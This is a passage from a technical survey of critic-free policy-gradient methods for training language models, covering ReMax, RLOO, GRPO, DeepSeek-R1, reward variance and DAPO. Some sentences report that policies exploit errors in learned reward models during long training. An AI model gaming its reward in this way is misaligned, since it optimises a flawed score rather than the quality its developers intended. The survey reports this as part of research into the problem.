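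ReMax samples one response to each prompt and generates a second by greedy decoding. It subtracts the greedy response's reward, which serves as the baseline, from the sampled response's reward, and multiplies the gradient of the sampled response's log-probability by the difference. Self-critical sequence training used the same baseline for image captioning in 2016. ReMax keeps the reward model and the reference model but does not need PPO's clipping range, λ, critic learning rate or repeated passes over each batch.

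Li and colleagues measured the memory savings on Llama 2 7B, using A800 GPUs with 80 GB each. In PPO, the reward model took up 4% of GPU memory, while the value network and its gradients, optimiser data and activations took up 46%. Removing the value network therefore saved about 46%, close to the 44% calculated earlier for a 7-billion-parameter policy. PPO fitted on these GPUs only with its optimiser data in the computer's main memory, which slows training, whereas ReMax fitted without this step.

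ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, even though it generates two responses per prompt. The speedup comes partly from removing the value network, which frees memory for larger batches, so it would probably be smaller on machines that already have enough memory. Li and colleagues report that ReMax matched or exceeded PPO's results, and suggest that this may be because it is easier to tune.

### A strong starting policy

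*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) questioned whether language models need PPO's variance reduction. Many earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, but the paper pointed out that the models in those studies started from random or weak parameters. A pretrained and fine-tuned policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so it samples from a small part of the enormous set of responses it could in theory write. The researchers therefore expected large, erratic updates to be rare.

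Researchers in machine translation had seen the same concentration of probability as an obstacle, because the policy rarely samples new outputs. Both views can hold, because a policy whose outputs vary little can have a steadier gradient and still explore too little.

To test their argument, Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 7B with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, using HH, Anthropic's dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where the gradient is unbiased but has its highest variance, and fell with each reduction in λ. On the simulated walking robot, by contrast, the best values of λ had been between 0.96 and 0.99.

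Clipping made little difference either. It affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which suggests that the policy changed slowly and the data stayed close to on-policy. Turning clipping off for both the policy and the critic did not meaningfully affect learning. Also removing the importance weights improved the reward slightly, if at all. Xiong and colleagues found that clipping did matter for RAFT++.

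Ahmadian and colleagues then treated the whole response, not each token, as one action. The reward model scores only finished responses, and nothing random happens between tokens apart from the policy's own sampling. The task therefore reduces to what researchers call a bandit problem, with one choice and one reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score. Every token now has the same multiplier, R minus a baseline, and the trainer has no use for predictions at intermediate tokens.

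The experiment with λ measured reward, not gradient variance, so its result has two possible explanations. The variance may have been too low to matter, as the researchers argued, or the critic may have been so inaccurate that relying on it made training worse.

### How well critics rank partial solutions

*VinePPO* (2024) presents evidence for the second explanation. A useful critic must be able to compare partial solutions. If a policy reaches the right answer 80% of the time after one possible next step in a half-finished proof and 20% of the time after another, the critic should give the first step a higher value.

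A trainer can check the critic, or value network, by sampling many continuations from each partial solution and counting how many succeed. *VinePPO* found that the value networks in PPO gave poor estimates on mathematics problems and were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps.

VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with averages over sampled continuations. These averages are unbiased, but the trainer has to generate extra text at many points in each response. VinePPO consistently outperformed both PPO and methods that give every token the same credit on several mathematics tasks. Token-level credit can therefore help if the values are accurate, despite PPO's poor results at low λ.

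### Leave-one-out baselines

The simplest baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues tried was the average of all rewards so far in training. It costs nothing to compute but ignores the difficulty of the prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator from 2019, samples several responses to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one. For a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is

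A_i = R_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

RLOO's baseline for response i does not depend on that response, so the gradient is unbiased. RLOO trains on every response it generates, whereas ReMax generates its greedy response only for comparison.

The researchers compared these methods on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia 6.9B, and on HH with both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's reference response. "Policy gradient with critic" is PPO at λ = 1 without clipping or importance weights.

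| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
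| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 prompts, so its sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. REINFORCE with a running average therefore did about as well as the version with a critic on the first two tasks and somewhat better on the third. RLOO did better than both.

The gap between RLOO and PPO probably overstates the difference between the algorithms. On HH, the Llama model trained with PPO averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so that run may have gone wrong. On the summarisation task, a PPO model of the same size from Huang and colleagues had a win rate of 77.6% in the REBEL comparison, close to RLOO's 77.9%. The two evaluations used different test samples, but they suggest that careful tuning could have closed most of the gap.

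RLOO outperformed RAFT most clearly when the reward scores were noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the reward model's output. At 3 and 5, the reward fell much more with RAFT than with RLOO. RAFT trains only on the top-ranked response, so noise that changes the ranking can replace the whole training target. In RLOO, the noise adds errors to the advantages, but these average to zero over many responses.

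### Three baselines on eight responses

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Suppose a policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each correct response, one of the other seven is correct, so the leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. For each wrong response, two of the other seven are correct, so the advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. The mean reward of the group is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

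| Baseline | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy response (ReMax), if it is wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Greedy response (ReMax), if it is correct | 0 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When the reward is 0 or 1, a policy trained with the greedy baseline learns only from wrong responses if the greedy response is correct, and only from correct responses otherwise. With the other three baselines, it learns from both.

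The leave-one-out and group-mean advantages differ only by a constant factor. If S is the sum of the other seven rewards, then

R_i − (R_i + S)/8 = (7/8) R_i − S/8 = (7/8)(R_i − S/7)

Multiplying 0.857 and −0.286 by 7/8 gives 0.75 and −0.25. The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response's own reward, but this only scales the expected gradient by 7/8. In plain gradient ascent, multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 compensates for this. For a group of G responses, the expected gradient is scaled by (G − 1)/G, as Venkatraman and colleagues also note.

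Dividing by the standard deviation changes more than the learning rate, because the divisor differs between prompts. If only one of the eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and if four are correct, each has an advantage of 1. (If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.) For large groups, the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The expected gradient is then

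∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

GRPO therefore maximises an arcsine function of the success rate instead of the success rate itself, as Davis and Recht proved in 2025. It gives more weight than RLOO does to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and later researchers criticised this weighting.

### How much noise a group baseline adds

A group mean is a noisy substitute for the policy's true expected reward, so the baseline adds variance. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) work out how much in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Their main analysis covers the leave-one-out form, without importance weights, a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

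Write g_i for ∇ log π(y_i|x). The gradient estimate for one prompt is then an average over all pairs of responses:

ĝ = average over pairs i < j of ½ (g_i − g_j)(R_i − R_j)

Each pair of responses raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward. Statisticians call an average over such pairs a U-statistic. Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition splits it into three uncorrelated parts: the true gradient, the sampling error that would remain with the exact expected reward as the baseline, and the extra error from estimating that baseline from a few responses.

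If the reward is bounded, the mean squared error of the estimate is

V/G + O(M/G²)

where V is the variance of the estimate from one response with the exact baseline, and M is the average of ‖g‖². The second term shrinks faster than the first as the group grows, so a large enough group gives nearly the same gradient variance as a perfect critic that predicts the expected reward for each prompt.

This can be calculated exactly for the one-parameter policy. If the policy answers correctly with probability 0.25, the variance for one prompt is as follows.

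| Responses per prompt | No baseline | Leave-one-out mean | Exact expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0527 | 0.0586 | 0.0234 |
| 4 | 0.0264 | 0.0176 | 0.0117 |
| 8 | 0.0132 | 0.0071 | 0.0059 |
| 64 | 0.0016 | 0.00075 | 0.00073 |

With two responses, the leave-one-out baseline is so noisy that using no baseline would be slightly better. With eight, the variance is 21% higher than with the exact expected reward as the baseline, and with 64 it is 2.4% higher.

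Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. They estimated gradients on 500 arithmetic questions for policies based on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With eight responses per group, the error using the group baseline was close to the error using the expected reward as the baseline, and with 32 and 64 responses the two were almost the same. Both baselines gave lower error than no baseline at every group size they tried.

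They also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a lower error, provided the length of the log-probability gradient is uncorrelated with the reward. The one-parameter policy violates this condition because its gradient is three times as long for a correct response as for a wrong one. Using the expected reward of 0.25 as the baseline therefore leaves some variance, which a baseline of 0.75 would remove entirely.

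A larger group also leaves room for fewer prompts. For N responses divided into groups of G, the variance over the whole batch depends on

(c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G) / N

where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, c₂ is the variance within prompts with an exact baseline, and c₃ comes from estimating the baseline. The first two terms match the formula from Choi and colleagues, who found one response per prompt least noisy when they had computed the baselines in advance. The third term makes very small groups inefficient when the baseline has to come from the group itself.

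The best group size is √(c₃/c₁), whatever N is. If it is 32, for example, c₃ must be about 1,000 times c₁. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at almost every checkpoint, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with groups of 64 or 128, but that test used one run per setting and the scores ranged only from 74.9% to 78.2%.

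Zhou and colleagues derive the best group size from a bound on how far the final policy is from the optimum. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from optimal. The one-parameter example violates this assumption because its gradient, p(1 − p), approaches zero as p does, so a policy that almost never succeeds has almost no gradient despite being far from optimal. The results on gradient variance do not need this assumption.

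### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers first applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on mathematics. They sampled 64 responses per question. Training raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO at a much larger scale. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised examples of reasoning. The reward added an accuracy score, from a program that checked the answer or ran tests, to a score for putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the policy had exploited them in large-scale training.

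Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, so the 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million responses. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew much longer as they began to include checks of earlier work and attempts at other approaches. The researchers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens near the end.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

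1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable reasoning examples.
2. They trained it with GRPO on reasoning tasks and added a reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.
3. They sampled responses, kept the good ones and used them for another round of supervised training, together with data on writing and other general tasks.
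4. They ran GRPO again on both reasoning and general prompts, with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit them.

R1's training had no critic but kept other parts of PPO in a weaker form. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training split each set of 8,192 responses into 16 batches, so the data became slightly off-policy after the first batch. In the first GRPO stage, the researchers set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so clipping took effect only once a token had become 11 times as likely as when the policy sampled it. They found that a lower value could remove the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

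The researchers also published a comparison of GRPO and PPO on MATH, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but activates 2.4 billion for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, a common default, but came close to it with λ = 1.

λ mattered so much partly because the responses were long. At λ = 0.95, the last one-step score, which contains the final reward, has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 positions before the end. Almost all of that token's advantage therefore comes from the critic's predictions. The researchers argue that such predictions are especially unreliable in long reasoning, where the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

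They also object to PPO's usual practice of putting the KL penalty in the reward, because the penalties add up over a response and may discourage long ones.

The comparison favours GRPO mainly because it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning. PPO with λ = 1 performed almost as well, but it required a value network and a search for the right λ. R1 shows that large-scale reasoning training can work without a critic, but DeepSeek published no PPO run at the same scale, so R1's success does not show that GRPO learns better than PPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success.

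### The costs of groups

The first drawback of GRPO is that it needs several responses to every prompt, whereas a critic can supply a baseline for a single response. Each response contributes to the gradient, but a batch of 512 responses covers only 32 questions in groups of 16. Generating and scoring responses can also be the slowest part of training, as the LoRA-PPO timings showed.

The trainer also has to wait for the slowest response in each group. If 1% of responses run to the length limit and their lengths are independent, a group of 16 contains at least one such response 15% of the time, and a group of 64, 47% of the time. In synchronous training, where every update waits for the whole batch, smaller groups would not help much. In asynchronous training, the trainer cannot use a finished response until the rest of its group is ready, and by then the policy may have changed. Venkatraman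 and colleagues point out that large groups therefore make the data more off-policy. To shorten the wait, DeepSeek used a decoding method that drafts several tokens ahead and checks them.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the policy has a 25% chance of solving a problem. One response makes good progress, which raises the chance to 90%, but then makes a mistake that reduces it to zero. With the exact expected reward as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, every token gets an advantage of −0.25, including those that made the progress. With a perfect critic and λ = 0, the good steps would get a total advantage of +0.65 and the mistake would get −0.90.

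Penalising the good steps in a failed response along with the mistake does not bias the gradient, because other responses with the same steps would usually succeed and make those steps more probable. But long responses soon diverge from one another, so a group of 16 may contain no other response with the same steps. The trainer then needs many more samples to separate the good steps from the mistake.

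## 2023 to 2026: when rewards vary too little

A group baseline gives no signal when every response in the group earns the same reward, because subtracting the mean leaves every advantage at zero. This can happen by chance. If a policy solves a problem half the time, half of all groups of two responses will have equal rewards, even though the true gradient is large. It also happens when nearly everything the policy writes for a prompt earns the same reward. The true gradient is then close to zero, and a better baseline or a larger batch only estimates that small gradient more precisely.

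### Why the gradient vanishes

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the expected gradient for a single prompt. For rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6LSσ^(2/3)

Here J is the expected reward, L is the length of the response in tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses. S is the network's sensitivity, which is how much its next-token scores can change per unit change in the parameters.

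The proof separates responses whose reward is more than c from the mean from those whose reward is within c of it. By Chebyshev's inequality, the total probability of the first group is at most σ²/c². Rewards are bounded, so these responses add at most 4LSσ²/c² to the gradient. The second group all earn nearly the same reward. A constant reward has no gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the responses in this group add at most 2LSc. Setting c = σ^(2/3) gives the bound.

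There is also a shorter argument. Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so

∇J = E[ (R − J) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The average size of R − J is at most σ, and the length of ∇ log π is at most 2LS. The gradient's length is therefore at most 2LSσ, which is a tighter limit because σ cannot exceed 1.

Neither bound depends on the mean reward, so a policy that always fails has as little gradient as one that always succeeds. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each batch, when the current policy equals the one that collected the data. The Adam optimiser does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with little reward variance still contribute little compared with the others.

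Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its gradient stays large when the policy rarely produces the correct response. Take a policy with one parameter that answers correctly with probability p, for a reward of 1, and otherwise earns 0. The reward gradient is p(1 − p), while the supervised gradient is 1 − p. With exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to reach p = 50% (the number of steps times the learning rate) is:

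| Starting success probability | Training on rewards | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear models. The time needed to train on rewards grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time needed for supervised training grows no faster than log(1/σ).

### Low-variance prompts in practice

To see how common such prompts are, the researchers sampled ten responses per prompt from the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. In NarrativeQA, for example, the task is to answer questions about a text, but the pretrained model often continued the text instead, so its responses scored about equally badly.

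PPO changed rewards less on prompts whose rewards initially varied little than on other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

Poor exploration could produce the same pattern, since PPO cannot reinforce a good answer it never samples. The researchers therefore ran a second test on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label. When that label was outside the original set, training on rewards could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with no sampling noise. Supervised training quickly learned the right label for every input.

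On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus gave 0.08 or less. A supervised phase before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. Supervised training improves the reward by itself, but it also made the gain during the PPO phase 5 to 18 times larger. With only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps in the supervised phase, the final reward was still 96% of that reached with the full phase. These models were small, and the tests did not use rewards learned from human feedback.

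### Accurate reward models can slow training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at 0 and fluent answers between 0.90 and 0.91, all in the correct order. Its accuracy is 100%, but if a policy always writes fluently, the scores of its answers barely vary.

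Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows training. The time a policy gradient takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing v by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. The bound applies to improvements in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

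The proof also has to show that higher derivatives are small when the variance is low, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training begins.

A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves true quality quickly. The inaccurate one scores a single excellent response much higher than the others. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every possible response, which a real language model does not have.

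To test the theory, the researchers used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its rankings, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy. For the remaining prompts, the responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale, then trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO three times on each.

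| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

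The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models did better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them compressed on purpose, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy usually does harm.

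The advantage of the imperfect reward models was temporary. When policies were trained with them for longer, their true reward levelled off sooner than with more accurate models, and could fall as the policies exploited the models' errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. A benchmark that ranks reward models without regard to the policy can therefore rank the wrong one first.

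### Wasted groups with pass/fail rewards

If a policy passes with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the reward variance is p(1 − p). A group of g independent responses is all correct with probability p^g and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^g. The probability of a wasted group, one with no reward differences, is therefore

p^g + (1 − p)^g

| Success probability | Reward variance | Wasted groups, g = 8 | Wasted groups, g = 16 | Wasted groups, g = 64 |
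|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost none |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates the success probability below which most groups are wasted because every response fails. It is 8.3% for groups of 8 and 4.2% for groups of 16. Doubling the group size roughly halves this threshold but doubles the compute needed for each prompt.

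Many groups can be wasted even when the average success rate is moderate. If a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%, but every group is wasted. More generally, a mixture of easy and hard prompts wastes at least as many groups as the formula predicts from the average success rate.

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight, using three seeds. Longer fine-tuning raised the initial success rate from 15.1% to 18.7%. But during GRPO, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts peaked at 80.6% for the version fine-tuned the shortest and 48.1% for the one fine-tuned the longest. In one run of the latter, the success rate had dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups would contain no successes and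 so provide no training signal. A DeepSeek coding model with an initial success rate of 35 to 41% did not collapse in this way.

Aphale and Liu describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which a policy with little variety produces groups with uniform rewards and then stops learning. This can explain why the policy failed to recover, but not why its success rate fell. Groups with uniform rewards do not change the policy, and at a success rate of 18.7% only about 19% of groups would be wasted in this way. In another run, they changed the fine-tuning loss to spread the model's probability more widely. The initial success rate rose to 60%, where about 2% of groups would be wasted, yet the model solved at most 21.4% of problems in ten attempts during GRPO, so reward variance at the start of training was not enough to make training succeed.

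### Skipping uniform groups

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to deal with wasted groups. The trainer generates responses for more prompts than it needs, then discards the prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*).

Replacing uniform groups with groups from randomly chosen extra prompts does not change the expected direction of the policy gradient. A uniform group contributes zero, so replacing it only increases the average contribution per group. If 60% of groups are uniform, the expected update becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as large, which in effect raises the learning rate.

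The direction does change if the trainer instead keeps sampling responses to the same prompt until the results differ. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 2% success rate would then have 6.7 times its normal weight, while one with a 50% success rate would keep almost its normal weight. Discarding groups also removes their contribution to any KL penalty in the loss, so the penalty no longer covers prompts that the policy always or never solves.

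Dynamic sampling fills the batch with useful groups, but the trainer still has to generate the useless ones. At a success rate of 2%, it generates an average of 6.7 groups of eight, or about 54 responses, for every group it can use.

### Spending responses on uncertain prompts

Trainers can save some of that compute by choosing prompts of medium difficulty. Kim and colleagues assume that all correct responses to a prompt have roughly the same log-probability gradient, and that all wrong ones do too. The length of GRPO's gradient is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. This is highest at p = 0.5.

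A trainer could measure difficulty before training begins. Aphale and Liu kept only problems that one of their fine-tuned models had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. But success rates change during training, as the drop to 2% shows.

Pilot-Commit, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, measures difficulty as training proceeds. In its version with 64 responses per prompt, each step goes like this:

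1. The policy writes 16 pilot responses to each of 384 prompts.
2. The trainer keeps prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. It postpones harder prompts to the next epoch and permanently removes those with 16 correct responses.
3. The policy writes 48 more responses to each of 128 selected prompts, and the trainer updates it on all 64.

The limits are asymmetric around 50% because hard prompts usually become more informative as the policy improves, while easy ones become less informative. To save time, the trainer generates the next step's pilot responses alongside the current step's additional ones, which makes the data slightly off-policy.

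| Method | Responses per step | Seconds per step, 14B model | Responses to reach target accuracy, 8B | Responses to reach target accuracy, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 248 | 1.56 million | 4.10 million |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 299 | 1.04 million | 2.15 million |
| DAPO | 24,576 | 453 | 2.70 million | 4.92 million |

These results are for Qwen3 models trained on mathematics problems. Pilot-Commit needed the fewest responses to reach the target, followed by GRPO and then DAPO. Its advantage was smaller with 16 responses per prompt, half of which went to the pilot. In that setting, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit. The comparison uses the first time a run reaches the target, so one unusually good evaluation can affect the result.

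Unlike dynamic sampling, Pilot-Commit discards groups that contain a signal. A prompt with one success in 16 pilot responses falls below the lower limit, although that success may be the most useful response in the batch. A prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time passes only 19% of the time. When it passes, its pilot contains 2.3 successes on average, compared with 0.8 across all its pilots. The selected data therefore gives less weight to hard prompts and makes those that remain look easier than they are.

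Permanently removing solved prompts also risks discarding some that the policy may later fail. In a GRPO run, 81.2% of the prompts that the policy fully solved in the second epoch were still solved in the third. However, in a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removal reduced responses per step by 23% with almost no change in peak accuracy.

### Spreading the rewards

Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance 100-fold but adds no information. In plain REINFORCE, it makes both the gradient and its sampling noise ten times larger. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scaling. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that rescaling did not change the differences between reward models.

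In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) change the spacing between rewards instead. For each group, they choose the rewards with the highest variance that keep the original order and mean and stay within the allowed range. They weight each response by its probability under the policy. The best solution has at most three distinct rewards: the maximum for the top responses, the minimum for the bottom ones and one value in between.

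For example, suppose four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the range is 0 to 1.

| Original reward | Adjusted reward | GRPO advantage, original | GRPO advantage, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.99 |

The variance rises about 17-fold. But if the trainer then applies GRPO's usual normalisation, the advantages hardly grow. The positive ones add up to 1.98 instead of 1.79, and the maximum for any four rewards is 2. The adjustment mainly changes how GRPO divides credit. The two worst responses now count as equally bad, and the difference between the middle two has grown from 0.1 to 0.8. A small scoring error that swaps those two would have a much larger effect than before.

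Yang and colleagues prove that the adjustment does not reduce the variance over all possible responses, and report significantly more efficient training than with GRPO. The theory behind the method shows that training must be slow when variance is low, but does not guarantee that raising the variance will speed it up.

### Useful spread and random error

Quark's developers blamed instability on variance in the reward, but both studies by Razin's teams found that training needs this variance. The two claims are compatible because variance can come from real differences between responses, which training needs, or from random scoring error, which only adds noise to the gradient.

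Suppose a scorer ignores the response and assigns a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip. The reward variance is 0.25, the highest possible for such rewards, and under 1% of groups of eight responses receive identical rewards. But the expected gradient is zero, because every response has the same chance of success. Dynamic sampling would keep almost all of these groups, and Pilot-Commit would treat the prompt as ideal. Kim and colleagues designed their method for verifiable rewards and leave noisy ones to future work.

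Filtering can amplify a verifier's errors, even when they are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the policy cannot solve a certain problem. The verifier rejects all the answers in about 92% of groups of eight, and dynamic sampling discards those groups. The other 8% contain at least one false success and stay in the batch. If many prompts are too hard for the policy, such errors can make up a large share of the training signal.

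When the error is random, a trainer can estimate the useful spread by scoring each response twice. If the errors are independent, the covariance between the two sets of scores equals the variance of the underlying reward, which is zero for the coin-flip scorer. But consistent scores can still be wrong. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance for every starting policy and the largest gains in its own score. The model was inaccurate, so those gains did not raise the true reward.

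## 2025 to 2026: new stabilising rules for long reasoning runs

GRPO was still hard to use, even without a value network. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, and it scored 30% on the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same model. The policy lost variety early, the rewards contained errors and training was unstable. Adding several rules raised the score to 50%, and other developers soon published their own.

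Most of these rules change how much each token counts. In GRPO, the log-probability gradient of token t in response i has the multiplier

A_i · w_{i,t} / (G |y_i|)

where A_i is the response's advantage, w_{i,t} is the token's importance weight, G is the group size and |y_i| is the response's length in tokens. Clipping sets the multiplier to zero once the weight has passed its limit in the direction the advantage favours.

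### DAPO

Yu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 512 mathematics problems and made 16 updates on each batch. They rewarded a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, and used no KL penalty.

**Asymmetric clipping** addresses the loss of variety in responses. In early runs the policy's entropy fell quickly, and some groups contained nearly identical responses. PPO's usual limit of 1.2 holds back rare tokens but not common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit because its probability would have to be 1.08.

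DAPO sets separate lower and upper limits on the probability ratio, 1 − 0.2 and 1 + 0.28. If each batch moved a token exactly to the upper limit, its probability would take 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50% under the old limit of 1 + 0.2, and 16 under the new one. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged because relaxing it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

**Token-level averaging**, used in DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response first and then over responses. In a group with one response of 100 tokens and another of 10,000, each response gets half the total weight, so a token in the short one counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO reports that very long responses often contained gibberish or repetition, which GRPO's average barely penalised,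 and both entropy and length rose. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which appeared in the same month as DAPO, also uses token-level averaging.

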